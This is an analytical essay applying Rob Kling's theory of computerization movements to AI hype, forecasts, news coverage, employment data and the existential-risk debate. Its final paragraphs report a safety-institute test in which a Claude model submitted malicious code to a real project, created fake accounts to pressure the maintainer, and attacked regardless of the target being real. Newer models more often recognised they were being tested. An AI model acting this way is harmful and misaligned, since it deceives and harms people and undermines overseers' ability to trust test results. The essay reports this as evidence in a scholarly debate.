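Gimlin and Rule, in *Computing and Social Change*, found the research ambiguous on whether computers made organizations more efficient, which would be a simpler explanation for their spread. They recalled the economist Robert Solow's remark that computing was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and presented Kling and Iacono's theory as an alternative to the efficiency explanation. A historical article in *Communications of the ACM* likewise treats the shared vision of a "computer revolution" as a central part of how computers entered American working life. But ambiguous evidence about efficiency doesn't prove that enthusiasm drove the purchases, because managers may have expected savings for ordinary business reasons and been wrong.

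Palen and Grudin separate deployment, when an organization makes software available, from adoption, when individuals start using it. Kling and Iacono's theory seems to explain deployment better than adoption. A movement can persuade an executive to buy Notes for a whole firm, but it can't give consultants unbilled hours to learn the software. The calendars at Microsoft and Sun didn't need a grand vision to succeed, and by the time of the surveys, employees hardly thought them worth mentioning.

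Hara and Rosenbaum thought the theory needed revising. In a 2008 article in *The Information Society*, they asked how anyone could tell whether a movement had succeeded, and raised three objections to the original concept. It concentrated on movements inside organizations, sorted them only into "general" and "specific", and assumed that they all had utopian aims. They started with 34 movements listed in a workshop's call for papers, removed some, and added others that the public viewed badly, such as spam and identity theft. They each placed the resulting 41 movements on five scales, then compared results and settled their differences. The scales covered whether a movement operated inside or outside organizations, how far the market drove it, how widely it affected people, whether it involved one technology or a bundle, and whether the public saw it as positive or negative.

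The groups of movements had so little in common that no single test of success could fit them all. Sales are a reasonable test for a commercial product but make no sense for hacking. Public recognition is a fair test for email, but Hara and Rosenbaum thought it unsuitable for artificial intelligence, which they described as familiar to only a few practitioners. They also judged telecommuting unsuccessful because few people had adopted it. Both judgements are now outdated, which suggests that any assessment of a movement's success should state when it was made.

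Their first two objections are sound, but the third stretches the concept of a computerization movement too far. Spammers and identity thieves don't campaign for a new social order, and public dislike of what they do doesn't give them a dystopian ideology. Virus writers have little in common with Kling's anti-utopian authors. If a computerization movement doesn't need a vision of a better society, almost anything that many people do with computers can count as one, and the concept no longer explains why hopeful stories are so persuasive.

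### From cases to forecasts

Most of this evidence comes from a few organizations, and researchers chose several of them because something interesting had happened there. Orlikowski studied one office for five months. Palen chose two companies where electronic scheduling was already common, and both had many engineers using software their own employer had developed. Such cases can disprove a claim that a technology always has a certain effect and show how incentives or training might produce a different effect, but they can't show how often each outcome occurs.

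Findings also go out of date as technology changes. In 1994, Kling was still using Grudin's analysis to explain the trouble with meeting schedulers, around the time Palen was finding them in everyday use. Kling acknowledged that it is "always debatable" what the present can reveal about a future with very different technologies or social arrangements. He had also conceded that social realism left a gap in the study of technologies not yet in use. Laboratory trials cannot easily fill that gap. As Grudin argued, it is difficult or impossible to create a group in a laboratory with the politics and motives of a real one, and group behavior can take days or weeks to unfold.

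Grudin's 1988 paper did quite well as a forecast. He wrote that calendars would become more valuable if people could also use them to book conference rooms and equipment, and that the best solution was to make sure everyone benefited directly. Microsoft later gave every conference room its own calendar, and 57% of survey respondents there named room booking as a reason for adopting the system. Grudin had also doubted that such software could succeed if people were free to refuse the extra work. People at Microsoft and Sun were free to refuse it, but most kept a calendar anyway, partly because they now wanted the reminders.

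## How the argument fares with recent AI

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many writers have complained about AI hype in terms like Kling's, mostly without citing him. Salvaggio (2025), in *Future Fatigue*, treats utopian and dystopian talk about AI as two forms of the same hype. He traces both to a loss of faith that democratic politics can achieve anything, and thinks both distract from dealing with present harms. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, complains that forecasts of superintelligence assume human interests don't conflict, which was one of Kling's main objections to the utopians. Neither mentions Kling. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) names Weizenbaum as a predecessor, but not Kling.

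The work that builds on Kling uses his theory of computerization movements. *Ontologies in Design* (2025), a paper on large language models, quotes his 1988 article with Iacono, including their warning that the computer revolution would probably be a conservative one that left elites in charge. In *Every wave carries a sense of déjà vu*, Han, Gstrein and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to AI and conclude that shared beliefs have driven its adoption as much as technical innovation has. Kling's essays on the utopian and anti-utopian genres seem to have had much less influence. Critics who make similar arguments aren't necessarily his followers, and their agreement with him doesn't show that his scheme works on current texts.

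### Amodei's hopes

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. He asked what would happen in the five to ten years after someone built AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could run as millions of copies. He called such AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and forecast that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into that period.

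Amodei's essay is close to technological utopianism in Kling's sense, but he is more careful about cause and effect than Feigenbaum and McCorduck were. He lists limits on how much intelligence alone can speed up progress: experiments on living things take time, useful data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and people have laws and habits. He discusses how slow clinical trials are, and he is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease because economies depend more on what people will do.

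He also expects conflict, mostly between countries. He sees no built-in reason for AI to favor democracy, so he wants democracies to limit their rivals' access to advanced chips and share the benefits of AI with countries that join them. He describes much less conflict inside the hospitals and companies that would use the technology. He admits that he has no full answer to how people would earn a living if AI could do nearly everything, and thinks a universal basic income would be only part of one.

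Amodei gives people's skills the least attention. A clinic would need staff who could tell when a system's advice didn't fit the patient, and he barely discusses how they would learn to do that. On resistance, he gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as examples of technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. He also worries about people who refuse AI and miss its benefits. This is close to the belief, common in computerization movements, that uncooperative people are the main barrier to progress.

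Amodei didn't treat the good outcome as certain, and he said he had deliberately set the dangers aside. He turned to them in "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), which covers AI systems that act against their makers, people who use AI to build weapons or seize power, and large-scale job losses. He included AI companies among the groups that might abuse the technology. But he thought nobody could stop AI development, because if one company or country held back, others would carry on. He gave a reason that readers can examine, which makes his claim better than the bare assertions of inevitability Kling criticized, though the conclusion is also convenient for the head of an AI company.

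### Yudkowsky and Soares's fears

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argue that companies grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has ended up with. They compare this to evolution, which favored people who had many descendants but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use birth control. They expect a superintelligence, an AI better than people at nearly every mental task, to have similarly unplanned goals and to kill everyone in pursuing them.

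Kling complained that anti-utopians show readers a bad outcome and no way to avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer a way in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and even the title is conditional. They want an international treaty under which governments would monitor large collections of AI chips and, as a last resort, destroy illegal data centers by force. They decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive but are very sure how it would end, much as a beginner at chess can expect to lose to a champion without foreseeing the champion's moves.

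*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes well the rivalry that keeps companies and governments developing AI when each thinks that stopping alone would achieve little. Once a superintelligence exists, however, the conflict becomes the one-sided kind that Kling described. The middle of the book illustrates this with a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that the one-sidedness follows from their argument, not just from the genre, because resistance won't help much against a far more capable opponent. The argument then depends on whether a superintelligence would really have goals that conflict with those of humans. The story makes the danger easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence for that premise.

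On skills, Yudkowsky and Soares are close to Weizenbaum, who described systems that nobody understands, and they compare today's AI researchers to alchemists. They don't oppose technology in general. They hope, among other things, that biotechnology could make some people intelligent enough to solve the problem, so the book Kling would probably have called anti-utopian contains a very utopian remedy. The book mostly leaves out ordinary cases in which an organization uses AI for some jobs, struggles with others and changes its rules after something goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that no one could change the rules after a superintelligence goes wrong. That is a serious reply, but it doesn't cover the years before one exists, when governments and companies would have to decide whether to accept their proposed treaty.

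### Hopes and fears in the news

Two well-known texts can't show what most readers see. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) did the kind of counting that Kling never did. They collected 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article's sources, language, and treatment of benefits and costs, and their coding agreed closely on a test sample.

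Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Very few articles used the grand language of hype, usually in a sentence or two connected with people from industry. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than hype. Nine in ten articles focused on the present. Only five of the 208 mentioned a fear of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

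This coverage looks much less like a contest between utopians and anti-utopians than Kling's account suggests, although he was writing about what technologists read, not daily newspapers. Some of it also dealt with social conditions, with 27% of the articles raising concerns about power, regulation or oversight. But a third of the articles described only benefits or only drawbacks. Those articles would fail Kling's 1990 test of whether a writer acknowledges that the opposite could happen.

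The tone of coverage varied most clearly with who was quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted no one with a stake. Part of the gap may come from the choice of story, because a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the developer, while one covering a wrongful arrest may not. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that Eggert was right to ask about sponsors.

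The study ends before ChatGPT, so its figures don't describe current coverage. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspaper coverage up to September 2023, which found more criticism than people had assumed. The tone also varies by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a large comparison of news stories, finds that cautionary stories are prominent in North America but warns against mistaking them for a worldwide consensus.

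### What AI can do and what people do with it

A forecast that a program will pass a difficult test is different from a forecast that hospitals will use it well. Kling's argument is mainly about forecasts of use, and evidence from the last two years supports it much better for those than for forecasts of test performance.

Enthusiasts have predicted what AI can do better than most of their critics have. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The public and the superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test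 of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Kling thought utopian writing was an unreliable guide to what would happen, but in this case the company leaders, who had the most reason to exaggerate, were only slightly wrong. This is a problem for anyone who judges a prediction's accuracy by its genre. A reader who discounted what the leaders said because they sounded like salesmen would have ended up further from the truth.

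One of Todd's examples reflects social response as well as technical progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue depends on customers deciding to pay, so forecasters underestimated at least one kind of social response too. The revenue figures don't show what customers gained from the products.

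Use across the economy has spread more slowly. "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (Fortune, December 2026) reported Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI and that use at work is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. A quarter is a large share for a technology this new, but the change is far less sudden than test scores might suggest. The quarter figure also probably overstates how much has changed, because a firm that occasionally drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganized its work.

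The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. Amodei said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did not find widespread displacement, but they found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Head Topics reported in "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (November 2026) that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

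Both findings could be right. Employers in the two countries may have behaved differently, and the number of people in work isn't the same as the number being hired. The Canadian result suggests a way to check the American one. If young people are also losing ground in jobs AI hardly touches, something else is hurting them, and a researcher has to show that the exposed jobs declined for a separate reason. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs removes the effect of a general slump but not, for example, that of a downturn that hit software companies hardest. Neither study settles Amodei's forecast, which still has several years to run.

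The best evidence of a benefit comes from a trial that specified exactly how people would work with the AI. "Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening..." (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial, which randomized about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the images, two read those with the highest scores, and the program marked suspicious areas for them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

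Radiologists using the program detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% in the comparison group, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, as ecancer reported in January 2026.

Kling would probably have liked this trial, more for its design than for its good results, because it tested a program together with a division of labor, trained staff and an organized screening service. A country where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram couldn't assume the same gain or saving. The trial also shows that a hopeful forecast with stated conditions can turn out to be largely right.

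### The dispute over hype criticism

The closest recent equivalent of Kling's reading is a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) of arguments that AI could destroy humanity or escape human control. In September 2024, they searched two scholarly databases and narrowed 233 results to 81 papers. At least two of the three read each paper. They looked at how it defined AI, how it estimated times and probabilities, and whether it discussed the money, institutions and materials on which AI depends.

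Almost none of the authors discussed background conditions such as chips, investment and politics. They generally treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities would keep growing. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow AI's growth. Another paper compared runaway AI to corporations that pursue returns regardless of the harm. Bareis and colleagues concluded that the catastrophes were "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers had to prioritize.

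Their main finding matches Kling's complaint, but their conclusion goes too far, because a paper can ignore where the chips come from and still be right about what a very capable system would do. They acknowledged that their databases don't cover every view in the field. They gave no count to support "almost no contribution", though they published the list of papers so that others could check. Thorstad's discussion of bottlenecks is a good example of a social and material argument, but Todd's results show that any such limits had not yet kept AI from exceeding most expectations.

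They also objected that numerical forecasts create a false air of precision, and such forecasts often do. But someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% acknowledges that it may not happen, unlike the writers Kling described, who treated outcomes as inevitable. Others can also score a set of such estimates later, as Todd did.

The bigger risk in this kind of criticism is grouping people by how dramatic they sound. Bareis and colleagues named the investor Marc Andreessen among those whose connections helped bring existential risk into American policymaking. But in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), Andreessen had listed existential risk among the ideas he considered enemies. He and the people who fear extinction both expect enormous change, but they want opposite policies.

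Some critics on the left think it is a mistake to criticize AI as "hype". In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define hype as a promise that AI can do something it can't, and they argue that exposing the promise doesn't change AI's real effects. Their strongest example is wages. An employer can threaten staff with replacement by a program that is worse than they are, as long as it is cheap and passable, just as fast fashion took customers from better clothes. They make a similar argument about the US government's use of AI to find foreign students whose visas it might cancel. If the aim is to frighten people into silence, mistakes may help, because nobody can be sure of being safe.

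Kling would have recognized this as an argument about incentives and authority. It is a useful correction to critics who stop after showing that a product works badly. But Blix and Glimmer offer no wage data, and they too readily treat each error as part of a plan. Kotliar's *Can't stop the hype* (2025) is more moderate and proposes a way of studying AI that questions the hype while recognizing its power to change things.

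People who fear catastrophe have a different objection. Bareis and colleagues, like Kling, want speculation tied to what researchers can already observe. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity would get only one attempt with a superintelligence and could not study a failure and try again. If they are right, waiting for field studies would be fatal. But this argument isn't enough on its own, because someone could say the same about any disaster that has never happened. It is a better reason to look hard for early signs than to accept any particular forecast.

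Some early signs come from a July test that the UK AI Security Institute described in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026). During the test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, though it often said such an attack would be harmful when they asked it separately.

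Blix and Glimmer had dismissed talk of language models "plotting and scheming" as misinformation. That dismissal is hard to maintain after this model used deception against a real person, whatever was happening inside it. The test is much weaker evidence for extinction. The institute had left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result depended partly on what people had allowed the model to do. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is difficult to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.
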